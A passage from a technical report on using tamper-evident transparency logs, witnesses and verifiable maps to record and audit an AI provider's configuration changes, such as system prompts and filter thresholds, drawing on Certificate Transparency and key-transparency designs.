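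After a year, the example provider's tree would fill 289 tiles containing 2.3 megabytes of hashes. The entries would fill another 286 files and take about 200 megabytes. To check an entry from January, a reader would download four tiles, two of them only partly full, or about 19 kilobytes. That is 34 times the size of the 544-byte proof a server could have computed, but smaller than a typical photo. A university or newspaper could copy the entire log onto a laptop in a minute or so and keep serving it if the original disappeared.

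Filippo Valsorda, who designed the tile format for certificate logs, runs a log called Tuscolo through his company, Geomys. It uses one server and costs $10,000 a year, including hardware, hosting and bandwidth, according to his *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that it needed two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory in April 2026. By 1 November it had 1.47 billion entries and was adding 14.5 million a day (Geomys, *Tuscolo CT log*, 2026). At that rate it takes in as many entries in seven minutes as the example provider would write in a year. The cost of computers and storage is therefore not a reasonable excuse for a provider not to log its configuration changes.

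Valsorda calls backups useless for a log, because restoring one returns the log to an earlier state. If the provider's server failed at 50,200 entries and staff restored last night's copy with 50,000, the operator would already have signed a tree head covering the missing 200. Once the operator added other entries in their place, consistency proofs from that tree head would fail. Outsiders could not tell this accident from tampering. The operator should therefore make sure that an entry is safely stored, preferably on more than one disk, before signing a tree head that covers it.

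A configuration log also needs stricter rules on downtime than a certificate log. Browser makers ask certificate logs to be available 99% of the time over three months, which allows almost 22 hours of failure. Certificate authorities can tolerate this because they can use another log. The example provider's servers refuse any settings that lack a log entry, so with only one log, an outage could prevent the provider from repairing a dangerous filter for most of a day. The provider should arrange to submit entries to a second log when the first is down.

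Tile-based logs are now in production use. Chrome began accepting certificates recorded in them in 2025, at first only if an older type of log had recorded the certificates too. That November, DeBlasio (2025), writing for Chrome's transparency team in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition because three operators already had tile-based logs approved. Let's Encrypt has shut down its older logs, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only tile-based logs in operation.

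### A general standard for signed statements

The IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, usually known as SCITT (for "Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust"), defines the messages that pass between provider and log, so a builder does not have to invent them. It treats Certificate Transparency as a special case. Once a statement passes the log's checks, the operator adds it to the log and returns a signed inclusion proof. The provider can attach that proof to the statement, and anyone with the operator's public key can then check it offline. The standard's term for the proof is "receipt", which can also mean a signed label on an AI response.

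The operator must log its admission rules and the list of keys it accepts, and must apply the most recently logged version. So if the operator of an AI log stopped requiring a start time in each entry, everyone could see when it relaxed the rule. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that statements may appear in the log in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them. A configuration log therefore needs start times and links to previous entries, in addition to each entry's position, to show which prompt came first.

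The architecture became a standards-track RFC in June 2026, together with a format for the signed proofs. The architecture does not prescribe a data structure, but the proof format supports the tree from RFC 9162. A companion document, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), defines the web requests for submitting statements and fetching proofs. The IETF had approved it by August 2026, but it was still waiting for final editing. It advises operators to keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need to verify a proof. For an AI log that could be many years, since a court might ask in 2032 which configuration was live in 2026.

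### Where the comparison with certificates fails

A certificate is useful only when its holder presents it to someone. To impersonate a website, the people who broke into DigiNotar had to send a false certificate to the victim's browser. Because the browser receives every certificate before relying on it, it can reject any that lack proof of logging, so an attacker gains nothing by avoiding the log.

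A newer design would tie certificates to logs even more closely. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to protect web certificates against quantum computers. This protection requires much larger signatures, and an IETF working group is looking for ways to limit the extra data. Under one proposal, Merkle Tree Certificates, each certificate would contain an inclusion proof and signatures on the tree, so a valid certificate could not exist outside a log.

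A provider's servers can apply a system prompt or filter threshold without logging it or showing it to the user, whose device receives only the answer. The user could therefore verify an inclusion proof for a cautious prompt while the servers used a reckless one. Software is easier to check because the user's device receives the whole program and can compare its hash with the log.

| | Web certificate | Software release | AI configuration |
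|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits it | Certificate authority | Software maker | AI provider |
| What the user's device receives | The certificate | The program | Only the answers |
| Who can recognise a bad entry | The website's owner | Researchers who examine the program | Mainly the provider's own staff |
| What happens if nobody logs it | The browser can reject it | The device can refuse to install it | It works as usual |

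Outsiders also find it harder to recognise a bad entry. Website owners know which certificates they ordered, so any other certificate for their site is suspicious. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the prompt edits its managers approved, but the company's own reviewers do, and they could use the log to catch a colleague who bypasses them. If its servers had enforced logging, xAI could have caught the Grok edit of May 2025 this way before users noticed it.

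Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may submit only some of their statements, and they advise recipients not to accept a statement without proof of logging. That advice cannot protect people who receive only the effects of a configuration. The example provider's own servers take on the browser's role and refuse unlogged settings, but outsiders have to trust that the provider has not switched this check off.

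## Choosing operators and witnesses so that everyone sees the same log

Inclusion and consistency proofs let a reader check one version of a log, but they don't show that anyone else has the same version. An operator that can tell its readers apart could keep two logs, each with valid proofs, and show one to the regulator and the other to users. Engineers call this a *split view*. Users may legitimately get different settings, for instance in an A/B test, but everyone should see the same log entries.

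### Two valid logs from one operator

Take the eight-entry log again, and suppose the example provider runs it. Entry 8 tells the assistant to recommend a partner's pharmacy whenever someone asks about medicines. The provider's servers refuse settings that lack an entry, and suppose users' apps check for one too, so the true entry has to be in the log they see. To hide it from the regulator, the provider writes a second entry 8, which describes a corrected spelling mistake, and signs two tree heads. Here $h$ is the hash of the true entry and $x$ the hash of the false one:

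```
     Shown to users               Shown to the regulator

        abcdefgh                        abcdefgx
        /      \                        /      \
     abcd      efgh                  abcd      efgx
               /  \                            /  \
             ef    gh                        ef    gx
                  /  \                            /  \
                 g    h                          g    x
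```

A user's app combines $h$ with $g$, then $ef$, then $abcd$, and gets the signed root $abcdefgh$. The regulator starts from $x$, uses the same three hashes and gets the other signed root. If both had saved the tree head from when the log had four entries, the operator would send $efgh$ to the user and $efgx$ to the regulator, and both consistency proofs would succeed. Neither reader can tell from their own log that the other one exists.

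*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that an operator showing different logs to different readers must keep doing so for as long as anyone checks, because each reader will accept only additions to the log they have already seen. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so if the logs first differ at entry 9, the provider must sign two versions of that entry and of every later one. At 200 changes a day, that means 73,000 duplicates in the first year, and sending one file to the wrong reader could expose the deception.

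If an operator signs two tree heads with the same size but different roots, they prove misconduct or a serious fault, because an append-only log has only one root at each size. Anyone who obtains both can show the contradiction without seeing the entries or asking the operator for anything. The proof remains valid as long as the signature method is secure.

A careful operator who keeps two versions of the log would avoid signing two heads of the same size, for example by showing users only odd-sized logs and the regulator only even-sized ones. Someone who compared a head of size 8 with one of size 9 would then ask for a consistency proof, and the operator could not supply it. But a missing proof is weak evidence, since the server might be down. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) therefore recommends that everyone who receives an alert about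 a missing proof try to confirm it independently. A monitor that has downloaded all nine entries can get stronger evidence by calculating the root of the first eight and showing that it differs from the root in the signed head of size 8.

### Gossip between readers

The obvious way for readers to check that they see the same log is to compare tree heads, which engineers call *gossip*. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposes three methods for web certificates. Browsers could leave tree heads at the websites they visit and pick up those left by other visitors, so that some eventually reach an auditor. They could return a log's signed promises about a certificate to the website that uses it. Or they could send both the tree heads and the promises to an auditor they trust.

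Each method poses a privacy risk. A signed promise concerns one certificate, so it reveals which site the user visited. A tree head is safer because thousands of people normally hold the same one, but a log could give one person a rare head and recognise that person wherever the head turned up. The draft therefore allowed gossip only about recent heads and excluded logs that issued heads too often.

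Browser makers never adopted gossip. In March 2017 the working group had no technical objections, little interest and no news of any vendor planning to deploy it, according to the history page for the IETF's *Gossiping in CT* (2020). Shore's *Minutes IETF102* (2018) records that by July 2018 the group was ready to leave gossip to a future group, and notes a concern that fears of tracking might prevent deployment. The IETF marked the draft dead in February 2020. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) blame the practical demands of such proposals, which needed changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties or a blockchain. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers collect the tree heads passing through them, so that users wouldn't have to. Even then, an attacker who controlled a victim's connection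 could keep the victim's tree heads from reaching honest routers.

Gossip suits AI services even less. Browsers visit many independent websites, through which they could exchange tree heads, while a chatbot's app usually connects only to its provider. If the provider carried the gossip, it could drop any tree head that conflicted with the regulator's.

Chrome uses a simpler method, in which some users opt in to sending Google a random sample of the promises they receive, and Google checks whether the logs contain the promised certificates. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) gives the chance of catching an attack as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of cases checked and $n$ is the number of times the attacker uses the false data. Suppose the example provider's app forwarded the tree head behind one answer in 10,000 to an outside auditor. The pharmacy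 instruction affects every user, so the auditor would receive about 2,000 conflicting heads a day. But if the operator showed a special log to one journalist for ten answers, the chance of detection would be 0.1%.

A forwarded tree head also doesn't contain the hidden entry. Treitz found in a formal analysis that gossip about tree heads lets a monitor blame the log for a split view but not identify who issued a false certificate. A user's app should therefore keep the entries it relied on so that investigators can see what the provider hid.

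### Witnesses

A *witness* is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. If users' apps reject any tree head without enough of these signatures, an operator that wants to show some users a different log must first get enough witnesses to sign its tree head. Users don't need to contact each other or the witnesses, because the signatures come with the tree head.

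*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, describes how an operator gets a witness to sign a new tree head. The operator sends the witness the new head, the log's size when that witness last signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old size with its own records and verifies the proof. Then it saves the new head and returns a *cosignature*, which is a timestamped signature.

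Suppose a witness last signed the example log when it had seven entries. The provider submits the users' version with eight, the consistency proof succeeds, and the witness saves the root $abcdefgh$ and signs. The provider then submits the regulator's version, which has the same size but a different root. The witness refuses to sign it but may keep the rejected head, which together with the first head proves that the provider presented two versions of the log.

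The witness's software must check a new head and save it in one step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave the older head on record, and the witness might later sign a history that conflicts with the newer head.

Witnessing takes little storage or computation. A witness has to store only the latest head for each log. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues on a log of 67 million entries, verifying a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds and signing took about 90. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are larger. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends them for new systems, at 2,420 bytes each instead of 64. Five of them would add about 12 kilobytes to a tree head, which is reasonable for a log that courts may consult years later.

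An operator could still add the pharmacy entry for users but keep serving the regulator the old seven-entry tree, which is genuine and properly signed. Sigsum (2021), an open-source project for transparency logs, noted that this attack leaves no misbehaviour that anyone can prove afterwards. The timestamp on each cosignature defends against it, because the regulator's software can raise an alarm if the newest signatures are more than an hour old. When the log hasn't changed, the operator can resubmit the same head to get a fresh timestamp, but a witness that has signed the eight-entry tree will not sign the seven-entry one again. The witness protocol still has no agreed way to deliver freshly signed heads to monitors, so anyone building a configuration log has to arrange this.

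### How many signatures to require

Let $n$ be the number of witnesses and $k$ the number of signatures a reader requires. To show two conflicting logs, the operator needs $k$ signatures on each tree head, or $2k$ in all. Only $n$ witnesses exist, so if $2k$ is greater than $n$, some must have signed both heads. An honest witness never does that, which gives the rule:

$$\text{dishonest witnesses needed} \geq 2k - n$$

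With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the operator has to collect ten signatures from seven parties, so at least three must be dishonest. The log also keeps working when $n-k$ witnesses are offline, in this case two. The last column of the table assumes that each witness is available 99% of the time and that failures are unrelated:

| Signatures required from 7 witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline | Time per year without enough signatures |
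|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | Under a second |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 minutes |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 18 hours |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 25 days |

Requiring signatures from five of the seven witnesses is a sensible choice for the example provider. Its servers would wait for the signatures before loading new settings, so requiring six could block its changes for 18 hours a year. Dishonest witnesses can also hold up the log by refusing to sign. If two refused, the other five would all have to be online.

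Small groups of witnesses offer little protection. One dishonest witness is enough to defeat a rule that requires two signatures out of three, or three out of five. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) uses both rules as examples, the first in a policy for testing.

The calculation works only if the witnesses are independent. Rudberg acknowledges that the three witnesses in Sigsum's first production policy, Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, have the same parent company. If that parent controlled three of the example provider's seven witnesses, it and the operator could split the log without anyone else's cooperation.

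Readers also have to rely on the same witnesses. Sigsum contributors observed that, in the extreme case, a user and a monitor could trust two entirely different groups, and the log could show each of them a different tree without anyone noticing. Smaller differences matter too. Suppose the provider replaces three of its seven witnesses and updates users' apps, but the regulator's software keeps the old list. Without any witness cheating, the operator could get one head signed by the three new witnesses and two of the four shared ones, and a conflicting head signed by the three replaced witnesses and the other two shared ones.

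The provider should publish each list of witnesses under its own fixed name and record every change in the log. Sigsum already treats its policies this way. After it releases a policy, it puts any change into a new policy with a new name.

### Witness networks in 2026

A provider need not recruit all its witnesses itself, because public networks already exist and one witness can serve many logs. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, an article from transparency.dev, describes two efforts led by TrustFabric, a team at Google. The first, OmniWitness, covered logs for Go modules, Android and other software. The second placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with custodians around the world. Their hardware and software are open to inspection, but according to the article, TrustFabric is the only organisation staking its reputation on the network. It would therefore be safer to count the 15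 devices as one witness in the quorum rule.

Many of the available witnesses are still for testing. By April 2026, TrustFabric was running trial witnesses and preparing one for production, according to transparency.dev. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the service is likely to have bugs and that outages do not page anyone. The witness also shares a machine with the company's production certificate logs, so one hardware fault could stop both. IPng Networks promises in *Certificate Transparency* to support its test witness until December 2029.

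The example provider could start with these services but should not depend on them for a log that blocks its deployments. It could contract with a few organisations that promise staffed support. Volunteers can be useful with a lower level of support. Sigsum (2025) contributors suggested a commitment of about two years, with outages of at most a few days at a time, and thought another witness would help more than another log.

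### Anchoring tree heads elsewhere

Instead of recruiting witnesses, an operator can copy its tree heads into a record it doesn't control. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (losfair, 2024) presents a program that copies tree heads from Rekor, a log of software signatures, to a contract on Scroll, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum had more than a million validators in August 2024, so an operator would find it very hard to show two readers different versions of the record.

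Anchoring the log's heads in a blockchain helps only readers who check the blockchain. A phone app would probably query a company's server for the chain's contents, so its user would have to trust that company. Each anchored head also costs a fee and takes time to become final.

Another transparency log is a cheaper place to anchor, but its operator could also show different versions of that log to different readers unless witnesses sign it. An ordinary log would accept two conflicting heads from the example provider, since both are validly signed, and someone would have to notice the conflict. Anchoring works best as a backup. If the provider anchored one head each midnight in two places, a split view that lasted past midnight would conflict with a public record even if three witnesses had been bribed.

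### How certificate logs have failed

Most known causes of certificate log failures are mundane. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In six cases, a log issued a promise to include a certificate but never included it. Five logs missed their deadline for adding certificates, and five were down for days. Of the remaining seven, four signed inconsistent tree heads, one lost data, one had a faulty entry and one had its private key compromised.

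The four logs with inconsistent heads produced split views by accident. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log. In 2017 another operator botched a database recovery. In 2020 an operator connected a test log to the production system's data and ruined two logs. The example provider should therefore give its test log a separate key and separate storage. Witnesses would also help, because they would refuse the second head before any user's app relied on it.

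Even a one-bit error can force an operator to stop adding entries to a log. On 30 June 2021, a monitor found that one of the more than 65 million entries in a log called Yeti 2022 did not match the signed root. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, describes flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn until one result fitted the tree. A single bit had changed, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the wrong root, so it could not repair the log and had to make it read-only.

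Ayer's test matters for a configuration log because a provider might alter an entry and blame an accident. Flipping one bit of a hash can't produce the hash of a different, readable prompt. Most accidents are harder to tell from tampering, and browsers don't try to distinguish them. Chrome's *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explains that Chrome responds to nearly every log incident as if it were deliberate. An AI regulator should adopt the same rule, so that a provider gains nothing by presenting misconduct as a mistake.

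Browsers can be this strict because a certificate usually carries promises from several logs. When DigiCert (2020) made its CT2 log read-only in May 2020, it expected existing certificates in the log to keep working. Certificates also expire, so browsers eventually no longer need a failed log. A configuration log must stay readable much longer, so independent parties should keep full copies from the start.

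The example provider's log would be too small to have some of the web's problems. In 2025 DigiCert recommended closing a log that had reached 1.25 billion entries, more than DigiCert had ever tested, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025). The provider would need about 17,000 years to write that many. It should still follow Ayer's main advice, which is to acknowledge an entry only after the log has signed and stored a tree head that covers it. He estimates that this rule, simple file storage and software that guards against configuration mistakes would together have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

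### Who should run the log and who should witness it

| Candidate | Independence from the provider | Cost | Uptime | Legal reach | Escrowed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | None | Small addition to its servers | High | Courts at home can give it orders | Already has it |
| A rival AI company | High, with a motive to find fault | Small | High | Often under the same courts as the provider | Should get none, to protect trade secrets |
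| A content network | Moderate, as the provider may be its customer | Small | Very high | Subject to orders in many countries | Needs none |
| A non-profit | High, unless the provider funds it | Needs steady donations or fees | Varies | Subject to orders at home | Possible under a confidentiality agreement |
| A regulator | High, but open to political pressure | Public money | Weak outside office hours unless it hires staff | Can demand documents and impose fines | The natural holder |

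Once witnesses are in place, the provider can reasonably run its own log. It could still delay entries or take the log offline, but it could not rewrite history without help from three witnesses. The provider also has the strongest interest in uptime, since its own servers depend on the log. There is a precedent on the web, where Let's Encrypt submits all the certificates it issues to logs and also runs logs itself. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft, specifies a log operated by the producer of the records. The backup log should belong to someone else, such as a content network, so that one company's failure doesn't stop both.

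Without witnesses, an operator's honesty matters far more. Treitz finds that web users still have to trust the logs, because browsers require two different operators to promise to log a certificate, but no major browser checks for itself that the certificate is in a log. An attacker who controlled two of the seven or eight accepted operators could hide a false certificate.

The example provider's seven witnesses could be a rival, a content network, a non-profit that runs certificate logs, a university, a consumer group and regulators in two countries. Content networks already do similar work. For example, *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* (Meunier and Galicer) describes how Cloudflare countersigns each new version of WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys.

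The quorum rule also limits how much these witnesses may have in common. No company, parent company or government should be able to give orders to three of the seven, because those three could make a split view possible. No more than two should rent servers from the same cloud company, or one outage there could halt every configuration change. A provider whose witnesses are all in California would break the first limit, even if every witness were reputable, because one government could give orders to all of them.

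Witnesses do not need access to escrowed content, and signing should not entitle them to it. If a regulator acts as both witness and escrow reviewer, it should keep the signing key and the confidential files on separate systems, run by different staff.

### Who reads the entries

A witness would have signed the pharmacy entry, because it receives hashes and checks only that the log has grown without losing anything. It does not see the instructions in a prompt, so someone else has to read the entries. Having several good witnesses does not ensure that anyone will.

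Monitors do that work. On the web, companies pay monitoring services to watch for certificates in their names, but these services can miss some. *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) warns that a fraudulent certificate may go unnoticed if a monitor returns incomplete results. A monitor of a configuration log can rule out gaps in its own copy by downloading every entry and recomputing the signed root, but its customers see only its alerts, so they can't check for gaps themselves.

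A monitor can also receive a bad entry and ignore it. Outsiders would not know whether it had received the entry, so Treitz models a remedy in which monitors sign a receipt for each version of the log they have received. A monitor of AI configurations could go further and publish a signed weekly list of the entries that a person had read.

For the example provider, software could screen the 170 daily changes to feature flags and routing rules and forward the unusual ones for review. A person should read the other 30, which change prompts, tools, thresholds or versions. At ten minutes each, they would take five hours a day, or 35 hours a week, about one full-time job.

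Funding for that job is harder to find than funding for certificate monitoring, because no member of the public owns a system prompt the way a company owns its domain name. Large customers have the clearest reason to pay. A hospital group that uses the assistant would want to hear about a change to the assistant's medical answers the same day, and several such customers could share a monitoring service. They would be less interested in changes that affect only the public, such as a slant in political answers. Newspapers and consumer groups might occasionally investigate those changes, but they are unlikely to read 30 entries every day for years.

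A levy on providers would be a steadier source of funding. If the monitor cost $150,000 a year, the example provider would pay about 0.002 cents per request. The regulator or an independent fund should collect the money and choose the monitor, because a monitor hired by the provider would risk losing its contract if it found too many problems.

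## Looking up which configuration is live

Witnesses and monitors help ensure that everyone sees the same entries and that someone reads them. Most users of an AI service only want to know which entry applies to them now. An inclusion proof doesn't show this, because it stays valid after a newer entry replaces the one it covers.

Suppose the example provider has launched three more services, and all four share its log and its 200 daily changes. The version for schools last changed on 12 November. On 5 December a teacher's app requests the current settings, and the server sends the 12 November entry with an inclusion proof. The server could send the same data even if the provider had loosened the settings on 1 December. To rule that out, the app would have to download the 4,600 entries added since 12 November, about 13 megabytes, and check that none concerns schools. *Key Transparency Architecture*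 (McMillion, 2026) describes efficient search as the critical improvement of newer designs over Certificate Transparency.

These designs use a *verifiable map*, a data structure that proves which value is current for a given name, or that the name has no value. For the example provider, the name would be a service and the value would be the hash of that service's latest log entry.

### One position for each name

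An entry's position in a log depends on when it arrived, so the latest entry about schools could be anywhere, whereas position in a map depends on the name. The operator hashes the name and follows the hash's bits down from the root of a tree, going left for each 0 and right for each 1. SHA-256 allows $2^{256}$ positions, nearly all of them empty. In this structure, which engineers call a sparse tree, the operator stores only the branches that lead to a name and treats every missing branch as a fixed stand-in value, such as 32 zero bytes.

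Suppose the hashes of the four names begin with these bits: `chat-schools` 0010, `chat-consumer` 0111, `voice` 1101 and `api` 1110. The tree needs only enough branches to separate them:

```
                     root
                 /          \
              h0              h1
            /    \          /    \
         h00      h01   (empty)   h11
      schools  consumer          /    \
                              h110    h111
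                              voice   api
```

To look up `chat-consumer`, the app hashes the name and gets 0111, so the value must be to the left and then to the right. The operator sends the value and two hashes, $h_{00}$ and $h_1$. The app then does three calculations:

1. Hash the name's full position together with the value to get $h_{01}$.
2. Hash $h_{00}$ and $h_{01}$ together to get $h_0$.
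3. Hash $h_0$ and $h_1$ together, and compare the result with the signed root.

If they match, the value is the only one for `chat-consumer` in that tree, because the name has only one possible position. With 5,000 names, the proof would need about 13 hashes.

The same tree can show that a name has no value. The hash of `chat-legal` begins with 1001, so its path goes right, then left, and ends at the empty branch. The operator sends $h_{11}$ and $h_0$, and the app fills in the zero bytes itself and recomputes the root. The hash of `chat-doctors` begins with 1100, and its path ends at the entry for `voice`. The operator reveals that entry's full position, which differs from that of `chat-doctors`, and proves that the entry is in the tree. If `chat-doctors` existed, the tree would branch once more to separate the two.

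A regulator could use a proof of absence to check that a provider has retired a service, or that it has no separate settings for a particular country. But the proof covers only the exact name looked up, so the provider could keep separate settings under a name that nobody thinks to check.

### A log of map roots

The root of a map depends only on its current contents. If the provider loosened the schools filter for ten minutes and then restored it, the root would return to its old value, and the map would contain no trace of the change. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) adds that nobody can efficiently prove that a new version of such a tree only adds to the old one.

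The operator therefore records every new map root, with a timestamp, in an append-only log, and witnesses sign that log's tree head. The teacher's app checks the value against the map root, then checks that this root is the last entry in the signed log.

Someone still has to check that each new map follows from the logged changes. For a small configuration log, any monitor can do this by applying each entry to its own copy of the map and comparing the resulting root with the published one. At 200 changes a day, this takes seconds.

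### How messaging services developed these maps

Verifiable maps were developed for encrypted messaging. A phone encrypts a message to Alice with her public key, which it gets from the messaging company. If the company supplies its own key instead, it can read the message and pass it on. Users can detect this by comparing security codes by hand, but Meta (2023) calculates that a group of 100 people would need 4,950 comparisons. *Key transparency* puts everyone's keys in a map, so Alice's phone can check that other people are getting her real key.

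*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) made these checks practical for individuals. In earlier proposals, someone had to track the entire log to watch one name. In CONIKS, the company publishes a new signed root about once an hour, and each phone checks only its owner's entry. With about four billion users, a lookup would take 1,216 bytes and a day's monitoring about 17.6 kilobytes. A test server with 10 million users took 2.6 seconds to process 1,000 changes. A laptop verified the hashes in a lookup in 159 microseconds and the signature in about 400.

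However, a phone had to check every hourly tree, because the latest one did not show which keys earlier trees had contained. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, by Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh, proposed SEEMless, a system that keeps old and new keys in one tree so a user can check the whole history later. SEEMless also cut the delay before a new key takes effect from an hour to less than a minute.

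Keeping every entry takes a lot of space. In *Parakeet*, Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2023) estimated that WhatsApp users create or change about 10 million keys a day, for which SEEMless would need some 27 terabytes in the first year. Parakeet reduces storage by up to a factor of ten and can delete obsolete entries after marking them for removal. Its witnesses check every update to the map and sign the root. With seven witnesses, it requires five signatures, as the example provider does. An AI provider should not delete obsolete entries, because its log is small enough to keep whole.

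WhatsApp launched a key directory based on SEEMless and Parakeet in 2023. Meta says the directory handles tens of thousands of key changes a minute. That was too many to add one at a time, so the servers queue the changes and add them in a batch every five minutes (WhatsApp, 2023). When a user opens a contact's encryption page, the app requests proofs for the contact's key and the user's own. If either key is still in the queue, the app shows the check as pending. In 2023, users could not yet check the history of their own keys.

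Cloudflare audits the directory in two parts, according to Meunier and Galicer. One service confirms that WhatsApp has issued only one root for each batch, and a slower one recomputes the tree to confirm that the batch only added to it. Meta's *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger* reports that Messenger now uses the same software library and that Cloudflare audits that directory too. The library is open source, and *Public Report* (Bakos Lang, 2023) describes a two-week review of it by three outside consultants. A provider that needs a map could start from this code.

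The IETF is working on a common protocol. Its working group had agreed on the architecture by April 2026, according to the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* page, but the protocol was still a draft in November. The protocol stores each version of a value under its own number and lets a user verify which number is the highest. If the latest version is 6, for example, the operator proves that versions 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 exist and that 7 does not. The operator could not produce a valid set of proofs for any other answer.

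By the same method, a name that had changed 200 times a day for a year would need 34 lookups and around 20 kilobytes of proofs. The example provider can avoid this because its configuration log already holds the history and a monitor reads all of it. The map therefore needs to store only the latest entry for each name, as CONIKS does.

### Hiding the list of names

If anyone can compute a name's position, proofs about one name can leak information about others. For example, the proof that `chat-doctors` does not exist reveals the full position of `voice`. A competitor could collect such positions, hash a list of 10,000 hospital names in a few milliseconds, and compare the two to learn which hospitals have their own entries.

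A *verifiable random function*, or VRF, prevents this guessing. The operator uses a secret key to turn a name into a position that looks random, so outsiders cannot compute positions themselves. The operator also produces a proof that anyone can check with the matching public key. The function must allow exactly one output per name. Otherwise, Melara and colleagues warn, a provider could store two values for the same name and give a valid proof for each. In the IETF protocol, the proof adds about 80 bytes to a lookup.

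A provider might want this for a product it has not announced, or for business customers who don't want rivals to know which AI they use. It must also control who can look up names, since a competitor could otherwise submit the 10,000 hospital names one by one. Each customer should be able to look up only its own name.

Hidden names make monitoring harder. The IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), an earlier draft of McMillion's document, notes that an auditor would see the number and timing of changes but not the names or values. The operator could also add fake entries to disguise how often real ones change. That is reasonable for a messaging company that wants to hide how fast it is growing, but an AI provider could use it to hide real changes among fake ones, and the entry counts in its quarterly completeness statement would no longer show how many real changes it had made.

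The example provider should therefore leave the names of its public services readable, ban fake entries, and keep hidden names in a separate map, giving a regulator the full list. When it launches a secret product, it should publish the name with its VRF proof. Readers could then link the product to its earlier entries and see how often the provider had changed it before launch.

### Choosing the names

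A lookup is useful only if the user asks about the right name. The IETF draft requires names to be unique and visible to users. In its example, a messaging app translates Alice's username into an internal number and looks up the key for that number. If nothing verifies the translation, the company can substitute the number of an account it controls, and the map provides no protection.

An AI provider could do the same with an internal label. If its server assigned each app a label to look up, such as `group-7` or `group-12`, the provider could send a journalist to a cautious configuration and everyone else to a reckless one, with valid proofs for both. The name should combine facts the user can see, such as the product and region in `chat-schools/eu`. The app should determine the region by a published rule, such as using the billing country. The provider also needs one fixed spelling for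 each name, because `chat-schools` and `Chat-Schools` would have different positions and could hold different values.

Each model alias needs its own entry. The IETF draft suggests that if a username can change, the map should link it to a permanent identity, and that identity to the keys. Similarly, one entry could link the alias `assistant-latest` to an exact model version, and another could link that version to the hash of its weights.

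A customer needs its own name only if it has its own settings. The example provider has 15 public names, 12 for its four services in three regions and three for model aliases. Separate settings for 5,000 business customers would bring the total to 5,015.

### Nobody owns a shared system prompt

Key transparency relies on owners to notice bad values. McMillion defines the owner of a name as someone who either makes every change to it or must be told of every change. Alice's phone has a record of the keys it created, so it can detect a false one automatically. In the IETF protocol, her phone stores the latest version it has approved and the last checkpoint it verified in the log. At each later checkpoint, the operator must either prove that no higher version exists or show her the new one. If her phone approved version 6 and the log contains version 7, the phone can warn her.

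A chatbot user doesn't know which configuration changes should have been made. The teacher's app can prove that the schools prompt is on version 300 and that everyone else gets the same answer, but not whether version 300 should exist. The provider's reviewers can judge that, but they would not expose a change the company wanted to hide.

Business customers are in a better position than users of public services. If a hospital group's contract fixes its medical-risk threshold at 0.70, the group can act as the owner of its name and demand to see every new value. For public services, an independent monitor has to act as the owner and judge whether each change is harmful, a judgment Alice's phone never has to make.

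In the IETF protocol, a search for an old version can stop early at certain entries, on the assumption that the owner has already checked them. If nobody has, the result is less reliable. McMillion and Linker also warn that a user whose device keeps no record between visits gains almost nothing beyond checking signatures. Many people who open a chatbot in a browser tab are in this position, so they would depend almost entirely on the witnesses and monitors.

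### When a map is worth the trouble

A provider with few names doesn't need a map if it gives each name its own small log, where the last entry is the current one. For example, to look up the schools settings, the app fetches a witnessed tree head of size 900 and asks for entry 900 with its inclusion proof. Every entry lists all the components, so the app needs only that one. If its start time is still in the future, the app also fetches entry 899.

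The provider should keep a list of its logs as an entry in a main log. If the list has 15 names, anyone can read it and see that `chat-doctors` is not on it, which serves the same purpose as a proof of absence.

| | One log per name | One map for all names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree heads to refresh each hour with 15 names | 15 | 1 |
| Tree heads to refresh each hour with 5,015 names | 5,015 | 1 |
| Showing that a name does not exist | Readers check the full list | The operator sends a short proof |
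| Keeping names secret | Difficult, because the list is public | Possible with a VRF |
| Additional software | Almost none | The map, a log of its roots, and monitors that rebuild it |

Each witness would need only about 11 seconds of computation a day to refresh 5,015 heads every hour, at the signing speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured. The administration would be harder, because every witness would have to register each new customer's log and keep its latest head. The public list would also reveal all the customers.

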